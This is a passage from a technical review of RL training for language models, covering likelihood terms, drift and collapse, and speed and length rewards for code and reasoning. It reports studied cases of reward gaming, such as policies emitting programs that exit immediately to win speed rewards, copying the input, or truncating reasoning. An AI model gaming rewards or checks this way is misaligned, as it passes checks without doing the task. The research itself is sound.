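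## Tests of whether a likelihood term prevents drift and collapse

Most experiments so far have compared accuracy. *VAPO* reports stable training, but none of its comparisons measures how much of that stability comes from the likelihood term. Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would train the same model with and without the term until at least one run drifted or collapsed. The best available evidence comes from studies of similar losses and of why reinforcement learning breaks down without them.

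### Insurance against a wrong reward

Training from human feedback often uses a reward model trained on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. The pairs cover only some possible answers, so the reward model may overrate answers unlike those in its data, and the policy then learns to produce them. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, prove that a supervised loss can protect against this.

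Their simplest example has three possible answers, with true rewards of 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. The data contain one comparison, in which a person preferred A to B. DPO, which trains directly on such pairs, then minimises

$$\log\Big(1+\big(\pi(B)/\pi(A)\big)^{\beta}\Big)$$

This loss reaches its minimum when B has zero probability, regardless of how A and C share the rest. A policy that splits the probability equally between A and C therefore minimizes the loss, even though C is the worst answer and was never compared with another. Adding the loss $-\log\pi(A)$ moves all the probability to A.

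The general argument imagines an opponent who chooses the reward model $r$. The opponent has to fit the comparisons but otherwise tries to make the policy look bad. The policy maximises

$$\min_r\Big\{\eta\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)+L_{\mathrm{fit}}(r)\Big\}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ is a baseline policy, $L_{\mathrm{fit}}$ measures how badly $r$ fits the comparisons, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the opponent's other aim. The policy gains nothing from an answer that lacks data, because the opponent can lower that answer's reward without fitting the comparisons any worse. Liu and colleagues show that this problem has the same solution as minimising

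$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)+\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The second part is an ordinary negative log-likelihood loss on text from the baseline policy. The experiments used the preferred answers in the dataset as this text, and the resulting chat models beat DPO on two standard benchmarks.

The proof requires the true reward to be bounded and to belong to the set of candidate reward models, which must satisfy some regularity conditions. The data must cover both the baseline and the policy that training is meant to match. Most importantly, the baseline must stay fixed throughout training.

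A self-imitation term breaks that last condition because its text comes from the current policy. If $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ were the policy itself, the two expected rewards would cancel for every $r$, and the opponent could not penalise anything. With successes only, the baseline is the policy restricted to outputs that the verifier accepts. At a success rate of $p$, the difference in expected rewards is then

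$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[r]=(1-p)\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{rejected}}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{accepted}}[r]\big)$$

which shrinks to zero as $p$ approaches 1. A policy that passed every check by cheating would be its own baseline, so the protection would disappear when it was most needed.

Learned reward models and unit tests also make different kinds of errors. A learned reward model is wrong where it lacks data, and more comparisons would correct it. In the theorem, $\eta$ and $\beta$ both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$ comparisons, so the weight on the supervised loss falls as $1/N$. A unit test that accepts a wrong program accepts it every time, so more rollouts just add copies of the error. A fixed set of successes checked by people or stricter tests would come closer to meeting the theorem's conditions.

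### DiPOD and the two drifts

A diffusion language model starts with a row of masked tokens and fills them in over several steps, often many at a time. It can reach the same text by filling in the tokens in many different orders, so the exact probability of a text is usually too expensive to compute. Trainers use the *evidence lower bound* (ELBO) instead:

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-D(y),\qquad D(y)\ge 0$$

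*DiPOD* (Jiang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes two linked drifts. Training can widen the gap $D$ between the ELBO and the true log-probability, and the gradient computed from the ELBO then drifts away from the true policy gradient.

Suppose a model writes two-token texts and is equally likely to fill in the left or the right token first. If it produces AA with probability 0.25 under either order, the ELBO and the log-probability of AA are both −1.39. If an update changes these probabilities to 0.45 and 0.05, the model still writes AA a quarter of the time, but the ELBO falls to −1.90 because it averages the two logarithms. If AA is a wrong answer, the loss improves even though the model makes the mistake just as often.

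In its ideal form, DiPOD alternates between two steps. It trains the model on its own rollouts until the gap is nearly closed, then makes policy-gradient updates. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with a small enough learning rate, such an update improves the expected reward unless the policy gradient is already small. The practical version combines the steps by changing the update to

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[g(y_i)+\beta\,\nabla\mathrm{ELBO}(y_i)\big]$$

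where $m$ is the number of rollouts, $g$ is the usual policy-gradient estimate, and $\beta$ is now the weight of the added likelihood term, normally 0.05.

They first tested this on a two-token model small enough to calculate $D$ exactly. They used two existing methods, FPO, which uses the ELBO for every rollout, and SPG, which uses an upper bound on the log-probability for rollouts with negative advantages. The gap grew substantially under both, and the added term limited its growth. They then trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an open diffusion language model, on Sudoku, two kinds of mathematics problem, and Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver makes a target number from a given set of numbers. The table gives accuracy with outputs of 256 tokens.

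| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO | 81.5 | 36.6 | 12.5 | 6.9 |
| FPO with DiPOD | 83.2 | 37.0 | 75.4 | 25.8 |
| SPG | 84.2 | 37.8 | 52.0 | 25.1 |
| SPG with DiPOD | 84.9 | 40.0 | 80.1 | 97.6 |

Training was also steadier with the likelihood term. The gains in mathematics were small, and the large gains on puzzles did not hold when DiPOD was added to SPG. Countdown accuracy fell from 68.8% to 44.5% at 128 tokens and from 70.3% to 55.5% at 512 tokens, and Sudoku accuracy also fell at both lengths.

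The results are also sensitive to the weight. On Countdown, SPG reached 55.5% with a weight of 0.03, 80.1% with 0.05 and 52.7% with 0.07. Each figure comes from a single run, and Jiang and colleagues warn that results can differ substantially between random seeds. Their Sudoku runs tended to finish near 25%, 40% or 100%, so a 72-point gain may partly reflect luck. The two-token experiment is better evidence about drift because it measures the gap directly.

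### Why DiPOD's result does not carry over

DiPOD's term covers every rollout, right or wrong. When rollouts come from the current policy, the average gradient of their exact log-probability is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=0$$

The probabilities always sum to 1, so raising the probability of every sampled output in proportion to how often it occurs changes nothing on average. On average, DiPOD's term therefore only shrinks the gap $D$. The ordinary language models in the earlier experiments have no such gap, because they generate one token at a time and have an exact log-probability. For them, the term would add noise and have no effect on average.

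A self-imitation term trains only on correct rollouts, so on average it raises the success rate. In a diffusion model, it would also tighten the likelihood bound on correct outputs, but wrong outputs are where the loss can improve by loosening the bound. Limiting DiPOD's term to correct rollouts would therefore probably remove much of its benefit.

With FPO, DiPOD's term adds 0.05 to every advantage, apart from the effect of clipping, so a wrong rollout's advantage rises from −0.58 to −0.53. A self-imitation term would leave it at −0.58.

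Jiang and colleagues also trained controllers that make a simulated humanoid robot follow recorded movements. They tightened the bound once, before reinforcement learning began, using the untrained controller's own actions and no rewards. The controllers then learned faster on all six movements. Because the tightening step did not depend on whether the actions were correct, this is further evidence that the benefit comes from a tighter bound and not from imitating successes.

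### Four causes of drift in agent training

In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on AppWorld, a benchmark where an agent writes and runs Python code to complete everyday tasks in simulated apps. Each of the 90 training steps used all 90 training tasks, with 32 attempts per task. They argue that this much repetition makes drift likely. They attribute the drift to four causes and adopt a remedy for each.

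Retraining the model without one remedy at a time measured what each contributed. The model trained with the full recipe solved 79.5% of the standard test tasks at the training budget. The last column below is an inference from how a self-imitation term works, because the experiments did not include one.

| Cause of drift | Remedy | Points lost without it | Likely effect of a self-imitation term |
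|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated tasks narrow the policy | KL penalty towards the starting model | 7.0 | Makes it worse |
| Several updates use the same batch | One update per batch | 17.4 | Makes it worse if unclipped |
| Tokens in long rollouts count for less | Equal weight for every token | 5.4 | None, if it also weights tokens equally |
| Partial credit rewards incomplete work | Reward only for passing all tests | 1.8 | Helps a little |

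Without the KL penalty, entropy fell to 0.038 late in training and the score on development tasks stalled at 81.6%. With it, entropy stayed at 0.217 and the score reached 87.3%. By this stage the average training reward was above 0.99, so in most groups every attempt succeeded and GRPO produced no gradient. The KL penalty still acts on such groups, favouring outputs that training has made less likely.

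A self-imitation term would also act on these groups, but it would reinforce whatever the policy already does. GRPO's weights on successes shrink as the success rate rises, so the term would have the most relative influence when the policy was already narrowing.

Reusing a batch did the most harm, although that comparison also doubled the number of updates and halved the data behind each one. VAPO's likelihood term has no clipping, which is a risk only when a batch is used for more than one update.

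The third cause arises when a trainer averages the loss within each rollout before averaging across rollouts. Each token in a 10,000-token rollout then counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token rollout, so long attempts where the agent recovers from an error get less weight per token. VAPO's term weights all tokens in correct rollouts equally, so it would not add to this bias, but it would not correct the bias in the main loss either.

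A self-imitation term is most clearly useful when the reward gives partial credit. A program that passes nine of ten tests earns 0.9 and one that passes all ten earns 1, so a bonus of 0.1 for full success doubles the difference between them. But rewarding only full success does this more directly, and the choice of reward mattered least in this experiment.

The KL result is surprising because the weight was only 0.0001. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, much larger weights only delayed the fall in accuracy. Pu and colleagues stopped after 90 steps, so their penalty may also have delayed a decline rather than prevented it. They also ran each variant only once.

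### Failures that the policy was confident about

Training can also collapse with only one update per batch. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown with GRPO and no KL penalty. Training stayed stable with two updates per batch but collapsed within 800 steps with one. With a single update, the policy being trained is the same one that generated the batch, so the probability ratio is always 1 and the clip never takes effect.

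This need not contradict the AppWorld result. Pu and colleagues trained for far fewer steps, used almost three times as many rollouts per step and kept a KL penalty. When Zhang and colleagues added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, the reward still crashed to zero around step 900. They tested no other weight in that setting, but a strong enough penalty stabilised a related method without ratios or clipping.

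They trace the collapse to rollouts that the policy already considers likely. Changing one outcome's probability from $p$ to $p+\delta$ moves the policy by a KL divergence of at least about

$$\frac{\delta^2}{2p(1-p)}$$

Changing a probability by one percentage point produces a KL divergence of 0.0002 at 0.5 and 0.0026 at 0.98, about thirteen times as much. *Likelihood-gated policy optimisation* (LGPO) skips every rollout whose average log-probability per token is above −0.15, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.86. LGPO remained stable with one update per batch. With several updates per batch, it roughly matched GRPO on mathematics.

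Skipping the same share of rollouts at random led to collapse within 100 steps, so the benefit does not come just from training on less data. Skipping high-likelihood rollouts only when they had positive advantages also led to collapse. Penalties on high-likelihood failures are therefore enough on their own to destabilise training, but this does not show that high-likelihood successes are harmless. About 45% of the tokens that LGPO skipped had negative advantages, 6% had positive advantages, and the rest had zero advantage.

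Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why these penalties do so much damage. The optimiser rescales its steps, so even a tiny gradient can change the probability of a token that the policy is almost certain to produce. The penalty for a failed answer also applies to every token in it, including those in correct steps that the policy had learned well.

A self-imitation term doesn't remove those penalties, but it might offset some of the damage. Suppose seven of eight rollouts succeed and all eight contain the same correct step. GRPO gives each success a weight of 0.38 and the failure a weight of −2.65, so their effects on the shared step roughly cancel. Adding 0.1 to the weight of each success gives the step a net weight of about 0.7. If the step appears only in the failed rollout, the term doesn't directly reinforce it.

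The term could plausibly make training steadier this way, but it would also reinforce the likely successes that LGPO skips. Training collapsed when Zhang and colleagues included even a small fraction of likely rollouts. The experiments do not show which effect would be stronger.

### Rise and collapse

*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) describes training Qwen2.5-7B at Meta on competitive programming problems, using REINFORCE and a reward for passing all the tests. In one run, the pass rate rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell to almost zero by step 200.

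Lin then trained models in chains of ten 20-step runs, each starting where the previous one had ended, and compared REINFORCE with GRPO. Both methods had five chains:

| Measure | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average peak pass rate in a run | 34.3% | 36.9% |
| Average pass rate at the end of a run | 16.6% | 20.4% |
| Runs that fell more than 20 points from their peak | 36% | 38% |
| Runs that fell more than 30 points from their peak | 11% | 6% |
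| Average pass rate at the end of the chain | 11.8% | 20.7% |

With GRPO, the model retained more of what it had learned from one run to the next, but the typical fall within a run was about the same.

These rates probably overstate the problem, because the score at each step comes from sixteen attempts at one randomly chosen task. The highest of twenty such scores would usually exceed the last one even if the policy never changed. Lin's other evaluations give further reason to doubt the rates. After five REINFORCE runs in a row, the 7B models averaged 12% on one set of Python problems and 42% on another, while an untrained 32B model scored 38% and 34%. The long decline to near zero in the 200-step run is less likely to be noise, but that was a single run.

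The REINFORCE results may be the closest thing to a test of self-imitation on its own. Lin describes the reward as binary and uses no baseline. If a failed program scores 0, this amounts to likelihood training on the model's own correct programs. Adding a self-imitation term would then mostly make the same updates larger, so it could not prevent the collapse. The results would also show that a policy can collapse without penalties on likely failures.

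A KL penalty did not help either. Lin tested three settings, each with three consecutive 50-step runs. The final pass rates were 6%, 75% and 22% without a penalty; 7%, 10% and 8% with a penalty weight of 0.05; and 0%, 6% and 0% with a weight that increased from run to run. Lin's explanation is that the penalty held each new run close to a model that the previous run had damaged. A self-imitation term has a similar weakness, because after a collapse the policy produces few successes, if any, to train on.

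Going back to an earlier checkpoint worked better in a small test. A 20-step run from the long run's step-50 checkpoint ended at 81%, while one from the step-150 checkpoint ended at 0%. Lin also tried chains in which each later run started from the previous run's peak checkpoint and stopped three steps past where the previous run had peaked. With REINFORCE, this raised the average result at the end of three chains from 11.8% to 22.2%. With GRPO, two of three chains did better than their counterparts without early stopping, but the third fell to zero in its last run.

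## Rewards for speed and brevity, and outputs that are fast but wrong

When a policy collapses, the trainer can see its pass rate fall. Problems are harder to notice when the reward also measures something else, such as a program's speed or an answer's length, because the total reward can stay high while correctness falls. A self-imitation term may help because it adds weight only to correct outputs, but how much it can help depends mainly on how the reward combines correctness with the other goal.

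### A reward that favours the wrong program

Suppose a trainer scores each program with

$$R=0.5\,c+0.6\,s$$

where $c$ is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 otherwise, and $s$ runs from 0 for a slow program to 1 for a fast one. A program that exits immediately without computing anything is about as fast as a program can be, so it earns 0.6. A correct but slow program earns only 0.5. The trainer can fix the order by adding 0.2 to the reward for correctness. Another fix is a *correctness gate*, which counts speed only if the program is correct.

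| Program | Original reward | With 0.2 more for correctness | With a correctness gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and wrong | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Slow and correct | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Fast and correct | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

The gate is the stronger fix because, on a hard problem, a policy often can't guarantee a correct program. It can only make a serious attempt or exit immediately. Suppose a serious attempt is correct 30% of the time and has a speed score of 0.2. With the bonus, its average reward is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.33, compared with 0.6 for exiting immediately. The bonus would have to exceed 1.1 for a serious attempt to have the higher average reward. With the gate, a serious attempt averages about 0.19 and exiting gets 0.

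The gradient identity in the section on VAPO shows that a likelihood loss on fresh successes acts, on average, like a bonus for correctness. With $\mu=0.1$ and half of the batch's tokens in correct rollouts, VAPO's averaging makes the effective bonus 0.2, the same as in the table. So the loss could reverse the order of the first two programs if the trainer does not rescale the advantages.

GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. Suppose half of a group is fast and wrong, with a reward of 0.6, and the other half is slow and correct, with a reward of 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this small gap into advantages of +1 and −1. The likelihood term then raises the weight on the correct programs from −1 to −0.8, so training still moves towards the wrong ones. The effective bonus would have to exceed 2 to reverse this. Adding 0.2 to the reward itself works much better, because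 it gives the correct programs the higher reward, 0.7 against 0.6, before rescaling.

If every program in the group is wrong, the ungated reward still ranks them by speed, so GRPO reinforces the fastest wrong program. The self-imitation term can't counteract this because it has no correct program to train on.

### Gates in practice

Several projects reward speed only when the program is correct. *SuperCoder* (2025), which trains models to speed up assembly code, gives a positive reward only to programs that compile and pass all tests, and the reward equals the speedup. *RLPF* (Jing, Cui and colleagues, 2026) also scores failed programs by how they fail. A program that doesn't compile earns 0, one that crashes earns 0.05, and one that runs but gives a wrong answer earns 0.10. A correct program earns at least 0.15, and up to 1.26 if it closes the gap in running time between a simple baseline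 and an expert's solution.

Jing and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B this way on 1,413 programming tasks, and the share of correct programs on separate test tasks rose from 11.1% to 54.6%. The full reward was also more reliable than a reward for correctness alone or running time alone.

A gate ranks programs in the right order, but the gaps between their rewards can be very uneven. Consider eight rollouts under this reward: one matches the expert, three are correct but slower than the baseline, and four give wrong answers. Their rewards are 1.26, 0.15 and 0.10 respectively, and their GRPO advantages are about 2.64, −0.30 and −0.43. Training pushes down the slow correct programs almost as hard as the wrong ones. A self-imitation term with an effective weight of 0.2 would reduce the push on the slow correct programs from −0.30 to −0.10. This may be the best argument for using the term alongside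 a gate, though the term would also slow the policy's move towards faster programs.

### Making running time learnable

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues at Meta, 2026) is the most thorough study of speed rewards. The team trained models to solve competitive programming problems in one attempt, without showing them how fast their programs ran. Ordinary tests were nearly useless for measuring speed because they took only 0.088 seconds on average, so the team generated about 350,000 tests with larger inputs and kept the 1,302 problems on which human solutions differed enough in running time.

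A program counted as top half if it was correct and ranked among the faster half of human solutions to the same problem. The table gives the percentage of first attempts that met each standard after 10,000 steps with Qwen 2.5 7B. All rows except the first use the new tests.

| Reward | Correct | Top half | Top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, original tests | 43.5 | 18.0 | 7.7 |
| Correctness | 46.9 | 20.6 | 9.3 |
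| Average running time, correct programs only | 43.1 | 21.7 | 10.9 |
| One reward for being both correct and in the top 30% | 46.2 | 31.3 | 19.1 |
| Gate, with a smaller reward for slow correct programs | 47.6 | 29.8 | 17.8 |
| Correctness and speed added together | 35.8 | 25.4 | 15.1 |
| Speed only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The last two rows show the problem with rewarding fast, wrong programs. When speed was the only goal, the policy stopped producing correct programs. Summing the speed and correctness goals improved speed, but correctness was about 11 points lower than with the correctness reward alone. Correctness fell less, to 42.2%, in another version of the sum that graded speed in steps and used time limits instead of rankings.

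Du, Luu and colleagues (2025) also used an additive reward in *Afterburner*, to train a model that repeatedly improves existing code. More of its programs were faster than human ones, but Chambon and colleagues point out that the share slower than every human solution also rose, from 0.33% to 7.33%.

Training with the plain timing reward lowered correctness by nearly four points, even though the reward was gated so that fast, wrong programs earned nothing. Such programs therefore can't explain the loss, so gating alone doesn't make running time a useful signal. The plain reward used the average running time directly, whereas the best reward ranked each program against human solutions on every test, averaged the ranks and applied a single cutoff.

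The results for larger models were mostly similar. For CWM, a 32-billion-parameter code model, the share of programs in the top half rose from 35.6% to 50.4%, while correctness fell from 71.5% to 70.2%. Qwen 2.5 32B also became much faster, but its correctness fell from 60.0% to 55.7%. Gated rewards that gave slow correct programs partial credit kept correctness above 59% and still put at least 36% of programs in the top half, which suggests that some credit for correctness alone can help at that scale.

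Giving correct programs more credit did not always help, though. On the 7B model, the researchers tried gated rewards that scored correct programs from 0 to 1 according to speed, then raised the minimum to 0.33 and 0.5. Wrong programs always got −1. The extra credit did not improve correctness, which went from 47.6% to 47.1% and 46.4%, and the share of programs in the top half for speed fell from 24.3% to 21.9% and 21.4%. Raising the minimum resembles adding a self-imitation bonus to a reward that already has a gate, except that it also narrows the range of rewards for speed, which could account for the slower programs.

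### Noisy timings and old ones

A program's running time depends on what else the machine is doing. When Chambon and colleagues repeatedly timed the same programs on the machines used for training, the programs' rank against human solutions moved by 41 percentage points on average. After they switched to separate machines that ran each program in isolation, averaged ranks moved by only about three points between measurements, much less than the 47-point gap between strong and weak solutions.

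GRPO can magnify the remaining timing noise. Suppose sixteen programs are equally fast, but a random fluctuation gives one a score of 0.52 while the rest get 0.50. GRPO subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation, so that program gets an advantage of 3.87, the same as the only correct answer among sixteen would get. Chambon and colleagues skip the division, so the advantage is about 0.02. They also found that cutoffs worked better than continuous scores, probably because most small timing errors don't move a program across a cutoff.

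One family of rewards failed despite the better measurements. These rewards set a time limit for each test, based on how quickly the fastest 30%, 50% or 80% of human solutions finished it. After 5,000 steps, between 31.0% and 35.5% of programs were correct, compared with 40.9% and 42.9% for two other speed rewards at the same point. In too many groups, all the programs got the same reward, so the model had little to learn from, and training became so slow that the researchers stopped it. A limit on every test is probably harsher than an average rank, which lets a program make up for being slow on one test by being fast on others.

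Timings also go out of date. The load on the testing machines changes, so an old program may look faster than a new one just because it ran when the load was lower. Correcting for such changes raised the rank correlation between stored and fresh timings from 0.54 to 0.96. The researchers still chose not to use a replay buffer, and discarding rollouts more than 30 steps old improved scores by 5%.

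This limits how a self-imitation term could use stored programs. The load on the machine does not affect whether a program is correct, so a buffer could store correct programs and ignore their speed. But the self-imitation term would then reinforce slow programs as much as fast ones. To favour the fast ones, the trainer would have to time the programs again.

### Slow programs or wrong ones

Tests can reward efficiency without precise timing, because a slow algorithm runs out of time on a large input. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained separate models that had to pass either all the tests or only those with inputs shorter than a set length, which ranged from 100 to a million. They then evaluated every model on complete test suites.

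On hard problems, models trained with strict tests wrote fewer programs that ran out of time or memory than models trained with loose tests, but more that gave wrong answers or crashed. The share of problems solved hardly changed. A 32-billion-parameter model showed this pattern on hard problems and a 7-billion-parameter model already showed it on medium ones, so it seems to arise near the limit of what a model can do. None of these rewards gave any credit to a program that failed a training test. The models trained with strict tests probably tried more ambitious algorithms and got them wrong more often.

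A program that runs out of time might contain a bug that it never reached. To check this, Zheng and colleagues gave such programs 100 times as long, and between 16% and 40% passed every test. A language model judged the programs that still ran out of time, and people reviewed the cases where its votes disagreed. Overall, 5% to 32% of the programs that had run out of time or memory turned out to be wrong, but the trade-off remained.

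Chambon and colleagues did improve speed with little or no loss of correctness, at least with two of their three models. The two studies' results may be compatible, because that improvement was an average over a whole test set, while the trade-off was confined to problems near the models' limits. The measures also differ, since a program that takes too long fails outright in one study but can still count as correct in the other.

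With loose tests, a self-imitation term would also train the model on brute-force solutions, which are false successes if the task calls for an efficient program. Stricter tests reject these solutions but leave fewer successes to learn from on hard problems.

Zheng and colleagues also moved along the trade-off without further training. They subtracted the loose model's weights from the strict model's and added the difference to the strict model. On 141 problems that both the strict model and the new one solved, the new model's programs were 1.14 times as fast on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.04 to 1.27. Moving the weights further in the same direction eventually made the output unreadable. Across the whole range of weights, 47% of hard problems were solved by some versions but not others, so the set of solved problems changed greatly even though the total stayed nearly constant.

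### Copying the input

A gated reward can also make a policy too cautious. If the task is to speed up an existing program, returning it unchanged is always correct but makes it no faster. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B to rewrite slow C++ programs. A wrong program received a reward of 0 and a correct one received a reward equal to its speedup, so a copy of the input received 1. They measured running time in a hardware simulator, so timing noise can't explain the results.

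Before training, 74.4% of rewrites were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. Models trained with GRPO or RLOO, a similar method that compares each rollout with the average of the others, ended up copying the input. More than 98% of their programs were correct, but on average even the best of 1,024 attempts at a problem was no faster than the original.

A copy always gets a reward of 1, so a rewrite that works one time in five must run more than five times as fast to get a higher reward on average. But the tail-likelihood method, TailRL, reached an average reward of 2.92 in the same amount of training. Policies with much higher average reward, which GRPO maximises, therefore existed, and GRPO converged on copying before it could find them.

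TailRL extends MaxRL, which gives more weight to rare successes, from yes-or-no rewards to graded ones. For rewards between 0 and 1, it maximises

$$\int_0^1 \log \Pr(R>\tau)\,d\tau$$

where $\tau$ is a reward threshold. In practice, the trainer shares one unit of credit at each threshold among the rollouts that exceed it, so a rollout that exceeds a threshold alone gets all the credit there. The method then subtracts the group's average credit. The same calculation works for larger rewards. Take sixteen rollouts in roughly the proportions seen before training:

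| Rollouts | Reward | Weight when maximising average reward | Weight under TailRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 wrong programs | 0 | −0.31 | −0.13 |
| 3 copies of the input | 1 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| 1 program twice as fast | 2 | 1.69 | 1.13 |

The usual objective gives the three copies a combined weight of 2.06 and the faster program a weight of 1.69. GRPO divides all of these weights by the same number, so their ratio doesn't change. TailRL gives the faster program three times the combined weight of the copies.

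A self-imitation term would favour copying even more. It would give all four correct programs the same extra weight, so three quarters of that weight would go to the copies. The copies do pass the tests, so they aren't false successes in the usual sense, and better tests wouldn't help. *Kevin* (2025) reports similar caution in a model trained to write GPU programs in one attempt, which favoured correctness over risky attempts at speed. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of behaviour "lazy optimization".

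TailRL produced faster programs, but any single attempt was less likely to be correct. On the test problems, the best of 1,024 attempts was on average 7.7 times as fast as the original. This suits someone who can test many candidates and keep the fastest, but is less useful to someone who needs one reliable program.

### Shorter reasoning and sudden collapse

Long reasoning is expensive, so many recipes reward short answers. The danger is much the same as with speed, since a model can always save tokens by giving up early. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, argue that a length penalty on wrong answers is the main cause of collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with GRPO and the reward

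$$R=c+0.3\,c\,(1-\ell/L)-\beta\,(1-c)(1-\ell/L)$$

where $c$ records whether the answer is correct, $\ell$ is the number of reasoning tokens and $L$ is the limit. They also gave a fixed reward for correct formatting. With $\beta=0$, length affects the reward only for correct answers. Each cell gives accuracy on MATH-500 and the average number of tokens. The untrained model scored 88.8% with 5,553 tokens.

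| Step | $\beta=0$, first run | $\beta=0$, second run | $\beta=0.01$ | $\beta=0.05$ | $\beta=0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6 / 4,678 | 87.8 / 2,778 | 87.8 / 2,879 | 88.0 / 3,366 | 86.8 / 3,874 |
| 800 | 87.0 / 2,977 | 67.8 / 970 | 65.4 / 1,005 | 62.8 / 832 | 82.8 / 1,812 |
| 1,200 | 84.4 / 2,255 | 59.6 / 591 | 65.8 / 901 | 61.8 / 991 | 66.2 / 1,453 |

All three runs with a length term on wrong answers collapsed, even at a weight of 0.01. Lee and colleagues report that, across all the rewards they tested, training collapsed in all eight cases where the length of wrong answers continuously affected the reward, and in one of the six other cases.

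Their explanation centres on GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose four answers to a problem are all wrong and have 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. With a reward for correctness alone, all four would have an advantage of zero. If even a small penalty proportional to length is added, the advantages become 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and the policy learns to give shorter wrong answers. The size of the penalty doesn't affect these advantages, because the division cancels it. This would explain how a tiny penalty could do serious damage.

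Under GRPO's formula, the advantages can't explode as the lengths become more alike, although Lee and colleagues say they do. With two unequal rewards the advantages are always 1 and −1, and with sixteen rollouts none can exceed 3.87.

A bigger problem with applying this explanation to the table is that the reward, as written, subtracts the most from short wrong answers, which should encourage longer ones. If the runs used that formula, pressure to keep wrong answers short can't be why they collapsed. Also, under 3% of groups contain only wrong answers, even for problems that the model solves a fifth of the time. In a mixed group, a penalty of 0.01 has almost no effect compared with the bonus of up to 0.3 for short correct answers.

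That bonus is at least as likely a cause. All five runs had it, including the run that collapsed with $\beta=0$. In the formula that Lee and colleagues list, GRPO-LEAD, an earlier method, gives every wrong answer a fixed −1 regardless of length, yet its score fell from 88.8% to 55.8%. Another method in the comparison subtracts up to 0.3 for length from every answer, including wrong ones. Its score fell from 86.8% to 68.0%, and its outputs shrank to only 561 tokens. This fits the proposed mechanism, but the method penalises length equally in correct answers.

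Lee and colleagues' remedy, ACOER, gives the length bonus only to correct answers. It measures length against a moving average of recent correct answers, and weakens the bonus whenever accuracy drops by two points or more over 100 steps. The model finished at 88.4% accuracy with 2,134 tokens. On the hardest of the five difficulty levels, accuracy still dropped from 78.4% to 74.6%. The result comes from one run of a small model and needs repeating, since the two runs with $\beta=0$ ended 25 points apart.

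### A different diagnosis

In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) blame falling accuracy on the training algorithm rather than the length penalty. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model with the simplest penalty, which gives zero reward to any answer over a token limit. With ordinary GRPO and a limit of 4,000 tokens, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling, which they attribute to three causes.

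One cause of the lost accuracy is noise in the advantages. Cutting off many answers makes rewards vary more within a group, and dividing by each group's own standard deviation then distorts the advantages. Dividing by the whole batch's standard deviation instead let accuracy start to recover after about 100 steps. Another cause is entropy collapse. The words that clipping left out of the updates were mostly unlikely ones such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Clip-Higher kept them in the updates.

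The remaining cause is a shortage of useful prompts. At the start of training, every answer earned zero on nearly half of the prompts, mostly because the answers were too long. Later, every answer succeeded on almost 40% of the prompts. Without a filter, average length settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit. Liu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on easy prompts. They discard prompts on which every answer earns zero or every answer succeeds, as DAPO does.

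With all three changes, the model recovered its accuracy while its outputs became more than 70% shorter. When Liu and colleagues tried other length penalties with the same recipe, the choice of penalty only moved the model along the trade-off between accuracy and length.

The two diagnoses overlap more than they seem to. The token limit gives every wrong answer zero, whatever its length, so it doesn't reward failing briefly. Both papers trace part of the damage to dividing by a group's own standard deviation. They disagree about whether to change the reward or the algorithm. Lee and colleagues used standard GRPO throughout, so the collapses they saw might not occur with Liu and colleagues' changes. Given the doubts about Lee and colleagues' explanation, the evidence for fixing the algorithm seems stronger. Still, leaving the length of wrong answers out of the reward is easy and probably sensible.

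### Imitating faster programs

No published experiment appears to compare training with a speed reward alone to training with a speed reward plus a self-imitation term, so the evidence on the term's effect is indirect.

Duan, Kanakaris and colleagues (2023), in *PerfRL*, use the most similar loss. For each slow Python program, a small model with 60 million parameters writes three candidates, and the trainer adds a faster human version from the dataset. The loss is

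$$L=a\sum_{r_i<r_j}\max(0,\,p_i-p_j)-\log\pi_\theta(y_{\mathrm{best}}\mid x)$$

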